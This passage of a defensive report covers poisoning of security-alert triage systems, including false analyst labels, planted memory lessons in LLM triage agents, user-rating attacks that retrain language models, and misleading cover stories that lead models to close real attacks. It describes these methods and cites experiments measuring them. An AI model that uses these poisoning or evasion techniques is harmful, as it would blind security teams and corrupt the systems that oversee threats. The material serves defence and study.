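| Chance of flipping each label | Certificate if 99% agree | Certificate if 99.9% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 4 | 8 |
| 40% | 19 | 34 |

With more random errors, the same level of agreement certifies more false labels, but the classifiers are less likely to agree. With *q* at 40%, about 99.9985% of the classifiers would have to agree to cover the thief's 60 false verdicts. A calculation that needs more computation certifies roughly twice as many false labels for the same vote.

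Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers by using a linear model whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. A program can then calculate a limit on how often random label flips would change the result, which takes little longer than ordinary classification. The features have to come from a source that the false labels can't influence, such as a model trained on other data.

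One experiment used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish to train classifiers and another 600 to test them. An attacker who could flip up to 23 training labels for each test image changed an ordinary classifier's prediction on more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81.3% of them under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the median smoothed prediction was guaranteed to withstand 175 false labels, less than half the number Levine and Feizi later achieved.

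Both methods count false labels without regard to who gave them. That is a poor fit for a stolen account, which can supply hundreds.

### One model per analyst

The company could instead split the training data by source and train one model per analyst, as in the version of SISA that gives each analyst a shard. The certificate would then count corrupted accounts, regardless of how many false verdicts each one gave. A cap on each source also limits a stolen account's influence, but it guarantees nothing about any particular prediction. The example below illustrates the idea, though no one is known to have tested it.

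Suppose the twelve models vote on a new email from the thief's campaign. Five were trained on verdicts from analysts who marked such messages malicious. Four others were not trained on the campaign but detect it because it resembles other phishing. The thief's model and the remaining two classify the email as benign, so the vote is 9 to 3 for "malicious". Corrupting two more accounts could only narrow the vote to 7 to 5, while corrupting three more could force a tie. If ties raise an alert, the attacker needs four more. The thief's 60 false verdicts would have been enough to suppress the alert in a single decision tree trained on all the verdicts.

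A certified vote can also be wrong. If only the thief has judged the campaign and it looks unlike other phishing, all twelve models may classify it as benign. With ties counting as alerts, that false prediction has a certificate of five accounts.

The main price is data. Each model learns from 800 verdicts instead of 9,600, and the five honest analysts who saw the campaign contribute only three examples each. Combining analysts into groups gives each model more data but makes the vote easier to corrupt:

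| Models | Verdicts per model | Corrupted accounts that can't overturn a unanimous "malicious" | Corrupted accounts that can't overturn a unanimous "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 800 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 1 | 1 |

This scheme handles specialists' feedback poorly. If only one analyst handles Turkish-language phishing, only her model learns from those emails, and the other eleven models can outvote it. The certificate also doesn't protect against an intruder who can log in as any user, or an outsider whose crafted emails reach every analyst, because both can influence all twelve models.

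Severi and colleagues doubt that certified methods suit security classifiers. They argue that these methods reduce accuracy too much for systems that can tolerate very few false positives, and that there are often too few malicious examples to divide among many models. To illustrate the tradeoff, they cite a certificate covering nine changes to the training data from 250 models on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi reported a median of nine changes with 50 models and only five with 250, which makes the objection stronger.

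The company could still train the twelve small models without using them to make decisions. It would train its ordinary classifier on all 9,600 verdicts, and a program would compare the classifier's results with the small models' vote. If the classifier passes an email that nine of the twelve models classify as malicious, a reviewer should find out which accounts' verdicts caused the disagreement.

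## What changes when feedback goes into a language model's memory?

The checks so far are designed for systems that turn verdicts into labels in a retraining set. Some newer triage systems use a language model to judge alerts and, instead of retraining it, save analysts' feedback in memory as written lessons, such as "invoices from this supplier always come from its own domain". When a new alert arrives, the system searches its memory for lessons about similar alerts and gives them to the model along with the evidence.

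One lesson in memory can have far more effect than one training label. In the twelve-analyst company, the thief needed 16 false verdicts to outweigh the 15 true ones at a threshold of 0.5, and then had to wait for the next retraining. With a memory, he could write in a single lesson that emails with his campaign's layout are genuine supplier notices, and it could affect the next matching alert a minute later. Thousands of verdicts on other events wouldn't weaken it, because the system retrieves only the lessons that resemble the alert.

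In other ways a lesson is easier to control. A reviewer can read it, and an engineer can test the system with and without it. If it turns out to be false, someone can delete it, and the system stops using it without retraining. But alerts already closed because of the lesson stay closed, so the company needs a record of which lessons the model received for each alert.

### Microsoft's triage agent

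Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent examines emails that employees report as suspicious, along with some identity and cloud alerts. It closes the alerts it considers false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. It learns from feedback only on email and collaboration alerts. The documentation, as of May 2026, describes these steps for an analyst who disagrees with the agent:

1. She changes the classification and writes down her reason. If she saves at this point, the system keeps the reason for audit and the agent doesn't use it.
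2. To go further, she selects a separate option to teach the agent.
3. She asks for an evaluation. The agent turns her comment into a lesson and shows it to her. The system also checks that the comment is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback on a similar one.
4. If she is happy with the lesson, she saves it to the agent's memory, where its status is "in use".

The documentation describes no step in which a second person approves the lesson before it takes effect. It refers to "approved" feedback but doesn't identify an approver, and the only other statuses are "not in use" and "conflict". Microsoft's page on the agent under its earlier name, the Phishing Triage Agent, lists the same permissions for viewing the agent's results and teaching it. One stolen analyst account would therefore be enough to plant a lesson. A Security Administrator can reject the lesson later,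 but by then the agent may have used it to close alerts.

Saving feedback only for audit is the closest this design comes to quarantine. A company could tell its analysts to save all feedback that way and have a second person teach the agent. Because the agent accepts feedback only once per alert, that person might have to attach the lesson to another email from the same campaign. The documented permissions would not enforce this rule, so an administrator would also have to check regularly for unapproved lessons in use. The feedback page helps with this by showing each lesson with its author, date, original comment and alert.

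Cleaning up after a stolen account would be slower because the administrator has to reject lessons one at a time. Removing the whole agent is faster but deletes all the feedback, so investigators should copy it first.

The conflict check warns whoever gives feedback second. That is the thief if an honest analyst has already taught the agent that the campaign is phishing, but it is the honest analyst if the thief got there first. Microsoft suggests rejecting the earlier feedback, which only an administrator can do, or rewriting the new feedback so that it no longer conflicts. A busy analyst may well rewrite hers or give up on teaching the agent. The company should send every conflict to a reviewer, because a contradiction between two analysts about one campaign may be the only sign of a stolen account.

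Feedback given in good faith can still be too broad. One of Microsoft's examples of well-written feedback is an instruction to treat any email with a billing request in its subject as phishing. That may suit some organisations, but in a company that receives its bills by email, the agent might classify every reported invoice as phishing.

### Testing a lesson on other alerts

Microsoft's preview shows an analyst how the agent interpreted her comment. The documentation describes no test of how the resulting lesson would change decisions on other alerts, and those changes can be large.

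*REFINE*, for example, keeps its lessons in a single document, called a skill, that a language model agent follows to triage one type of alert. A second model call revises the skill based on the agent's mistakes on a batch of five alerts. In one run on alerts about stolen login credentials, two of the revisions got all five alerts in their batch right but only 22 and 21 of the full set of 100. REFINE tests every surviving revision on the full set, so it didn't deploy either of them.

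A company can do the same with individual lessons by running the agent on last month's alerts with and without the new lesson, then listing the decisions that changed. For the thief's lesson, the list might include all 75 messages from his campaign, 15 of which his colleagues had marked malicious. If he writes the lesson before the campaign starts, the list will be empty. A lesson that changes no past decision is also worth questioning, since its author presumably had some email in mind. Each lesson needs its own test because a harmful rule can pass when tested together with a useful one, as the SkillOpt experiments showed.

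Some lessons have to take effect before a full review, for instance when the agent suddenly starts labeling a supplier's invoices as phishing. These lessons are exceptions, so they should be as narrow and expire as quickly as other exceptions.

### One standard from many analysts

*REFINE* builds its first skill from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss them. It then looks for the skill *S* that solves this problem:

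maximise accuracy(*S*), subject to recall(*S*) = 1.

Recall here is measured on the alerts that analysts escalated, so the skill may dismiss as many harmless alerts as it can but must not miss any threat in the set. If no skill meets this condition, all the alerts go to people.

The researchers tested this on four types of alert from a large company's SOC, using 150 later alerts of each type. The table compares the skill with the same language model without one:

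| Alert type | Threats in the test | Recall without a skill | Recall with REFINE | Accuracy without a skill | Accuracy with REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 97.7% | 100% | 49.0% | 63.0% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 77.3% | 80.7% | 72.0% | 77.7% |
| Stolen credentials | 19 | 82.7% | 100% | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 100% | 88.7% | 98.3% |

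Perfect recall on past alerts did not guarantee perfect recall on later ones. For stolen-credential alerts, accuracy fell from 90.7% on the original 100 alerts to 53.7% on later ones, largely because most of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared before. The skill wrongly escalated about half of the harmless alerts from these new programs but missed no threats.

All these figures count the analysts' decisions as correct. When analysts disagree, REFINE tries to combine their standards into one. Its instructions tell the model not to draw conclusions just because two alerts look alike, and to look for other differences that might explain why analysts treated them differently. This is sensible when the analysts are honest, but if the set includes the thief's verdicts, the model would look for whatever distinguishes his emails from other phishing and might write it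 into the skill as a reason to dismiss them.

The condition on recall wouldn't prevent this. A phishing email that the thief has dismissed counts as harmless, so a skill can miss it and still have perfect recall. A skill that escalates it loses accuracy, and REFINE would treat the escalation as a mistake to fix.

False "escalate" verdicts cause the opposite problem. A single false verdict on a harmless alert rules out every skill that would dismiss that alert, and any skill that remains might have to escalate many similar alerts too. An attacker could exploit this to keep the analysts busy.

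REFINE does have two features that would make a bad rule easier to remove. Its finished skills were about 4,100 to 7,600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), short enough for a reviewer to read in full. A competing method that keeps adding rules produced 18,000 to 58,000 tokens. REFINE also starts again from recent alerts whenever it detects a problem, so a false verdict eventually drops out, although true verdicts on older attacks do too.

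### Can software recognise a false lesson?

An automatic filter could screen lessons before they enter the memory. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, a memory store for AI assistants that the author's company develops. The test used 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short conversations that stated a wrong answer in ordinary words. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store and reduced the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

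The filter blocked none of them, although in another test it caught 83.2% of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts designed to look suspicious. Hidden instructions have a recognisable form that false statements lack. To reject "this supplier uses that domain", the filter would need information on which domain the supplier uses.

The second defence in Aegis ranks memories partly by where they came from:

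score = *w*ₛ · similarity + *w*ₜ · trust + other terms.

Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for untrusted sources, such as web pages, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, a trusted memory stays ahead of an untrusted one as long as the untrusted one's lead in similarity is less than

0.7 · *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32 over the true ones.

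| Ranking | *w*ₛ | *w*ₜ | Lead that trust can offset | Accuracy with false memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ignored | – | – | None | 30.0% |
| Original settings | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| Stronger settings | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% |

The original settings made no measurable difference. The stronger ones helped, but mostly by excluding untrusted memories altogether. When Karunanidhi removed the false memories and labelled the true evidence untrusted, the stronger settings kept that evidence out of the results for all 120 questions. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, mostly because the assistant said it didn't know.

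A SOC would have trouble with either setting. The thief writes his lesson from a trusted analyst account, so ranking by trust doesn't stop him. If the company gives new analysts a low trust score to be safe, their lessons may never reach the model.

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but has not built this. A similar limit for lessons could allow the model at most one lesson from each analyst for each alert. This would stop a thief from filling the model's context with variants of one false lesson, but it would help only if somebody else had written a lesson about similar emails.

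As with false verdicts, the share of bad entries in the whole collection is a poor measure of the danger, because a few can make up much of what the model receives. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested a data-analysis agent whose memory held 110 records, of which 10 (9%) described unsafe ways of working. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were unsafe. These figures cover only retrieval and don't show how often the agent followed the bad advice.

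Watching the agent's behaviour doesn't reliably reveal a false memory either. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks in which an agent looks up a planted instruction and then sends data to the attacker. The agent's log shows a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message, but harmless work often looks the same. A detector for this pattern falsely flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the test. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be correct. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but has since withdrawn that advice.

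In some systems the log doesn't show the lookup, because the surrounding software retrieves the memories and inserts them into the model's input without a request from the agent. Leong points out that standard monitoring tools can record this step separately. For a triage agent, such a record would also let the company find every alert that a withdrawn lesson might have affected.

Besides lessons, a triage agent may read logs, tickets and colleagues' notes, and anyone who can write in those can influence its verdicts without teaching it anything. In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) tested four language models on alerts with misleading text in this kind of evidence. Adding the text changed the severity rating from correct to wrong in 19% to 25% of cases. Their defence, which removes suspicious text and applies fixed rules to the rating, reduced this to 2% to 6%. They wrote the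 rules by hand for situations like those in the test, so the defence may do less well elsewhere. Removing suspicious text can also destroy evidence, since a strange web address may be what an investigator needs.

A false note in a ticket normally affects one case. But if the agent summarises old tickets into its memory, the note keeps affecting later cases, like a lesson that never went through quarantine. These summaries need the same review as lessons, with the original ticket's author treated as the source.

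### Feedback that changes the model itself

Some companies train their language models on user feedback. Users rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One user's ratings might seem harmless among so many, especially since users can't choose what the model says.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user could change what a language model tells everyone. The user words requests so that the model sometimes gives false answers, then approves only those. In their experiments, a few hundred interactions could teach a model invented facts, false financial news or insecure programming habits. The attack worked with two common training methods.

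In a test that gave the attacker more access than an ordinary user has, the researchers put 200 poisoned examples directly into a training set of 2,000. Afterwards the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the change. These were small models trained on simulated feedback, and one poisoned example in ten is a high proportion. A large provider's users would probably supply far more honest ratings, but ratings on unrelated subjects may not help much, for the same reason that a larger training set doesn't protect a classifier.

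A company can read and delete a false lesson in a language model's memory, but not one trained into the model's weights. Fixing the weights would require the same records, tests and retraining as fixing a poisoned classifier. If a security vendor trained one shared model on feedback from all its customers, a stolen account at one customer could also affect the others. Keeping a separate memory for each customer avoids this.

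### When the verdict comes from a model

Triage agents also produce verdicts. If an agent closes an alert as benign and the case database stores the closure like any other, the next training job may use it as an analyst's judgement.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how often such closures are wrong. He simulated a large company's network with 26 types of attack and gave the resulting alerts to two of Google's language models. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms. They also closed many real attacks, and closed more when an attacker could write a cover story into the evidence, see the verdict and try again:

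| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks that lost all their alerts | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Attacks closed with no cover story, in a separate test | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Share of the remaining attacks closed after retries | 56% within eight attempts | 17% within four attempts |

Direct commands to the model rarely worked. The successful texts contained ordinary explanations, such as a claim that a team had authorised the activity. Telling the model to treat all evidence as data didn't help, because a false explanation can mislead the model even when it is treated as data.

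The simulation comes from a single author and may not match any real network. But if real models make similar mistakes, using their closures as training labels would teach a classifier to ignore the attacks they already miss. An attacker with a good cover story could then poison the classifier without access to an analyst's account. Minnei and colleagues found that, with malware, retraining on a model's own predictions worked badly even without an attacker.

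Every model verdict therefore needs its own source label that records the model's version and the skill or lessons it used. If a company allows such verdicts into quarantine at all, it should count all of one model's verdicts on an event family as a single judgement. Two agents that run on the same model or read the same memory are not independent sources either.

Running the model again on the same alert adds little. In one repeat of Canale's test, the model gave each of the 169 alerts the same verdict as before. Gemini 4 missed 31% of attacks here. Three independent reviewers with that error rate would all miss the same attack about 3% of the time, but three runs of one model that always gives the same answer would all miss it 31% of the time. A different model may help more, but the same cover story could mislead it too.

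The model's stated confidence can't replace a second source. Canale also trained a small model for triage, and every trained version output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, right or wrong. A training job that weighted verdicts by confidence would have given the model's mistakes as much weight as its correct answers.

An agent's own decisions can also appear to confirm the feedback that led to them. Suppose the thief's lesson leads the agent to close 40 of his emails. A report might then list 40 successful uses of the lesson and no complaints, although all 40 closures follow from one sentence. *REFINE* could create a similar feedback loop, since it rebuilds its skill from recent records of how the SOC handled its alerts. Once the agent is running, those records include its own closures unless somebody filters them out.

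A reviewer should still examine an email when the agent and an analyst disagree about it, for example when the agent calls it malicious and the analyst has called it benign. But the agent's agreement shouldn't release an analyst's verdict from quarantine or count as an outcome. An analyst who simply accepts the agent's answer hasn't given a second opinion, so her record should say what she checked herself.

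The company can also limit which alerts the model may close. In Canale's recommended design, fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. Of 127 attacks the system detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, though it missed four attacks in a further test on three new simulated networks. Such rules also mean that analysts keep judging the most serious alerts, and the company needs their verdicts to notice when the model is wrong.
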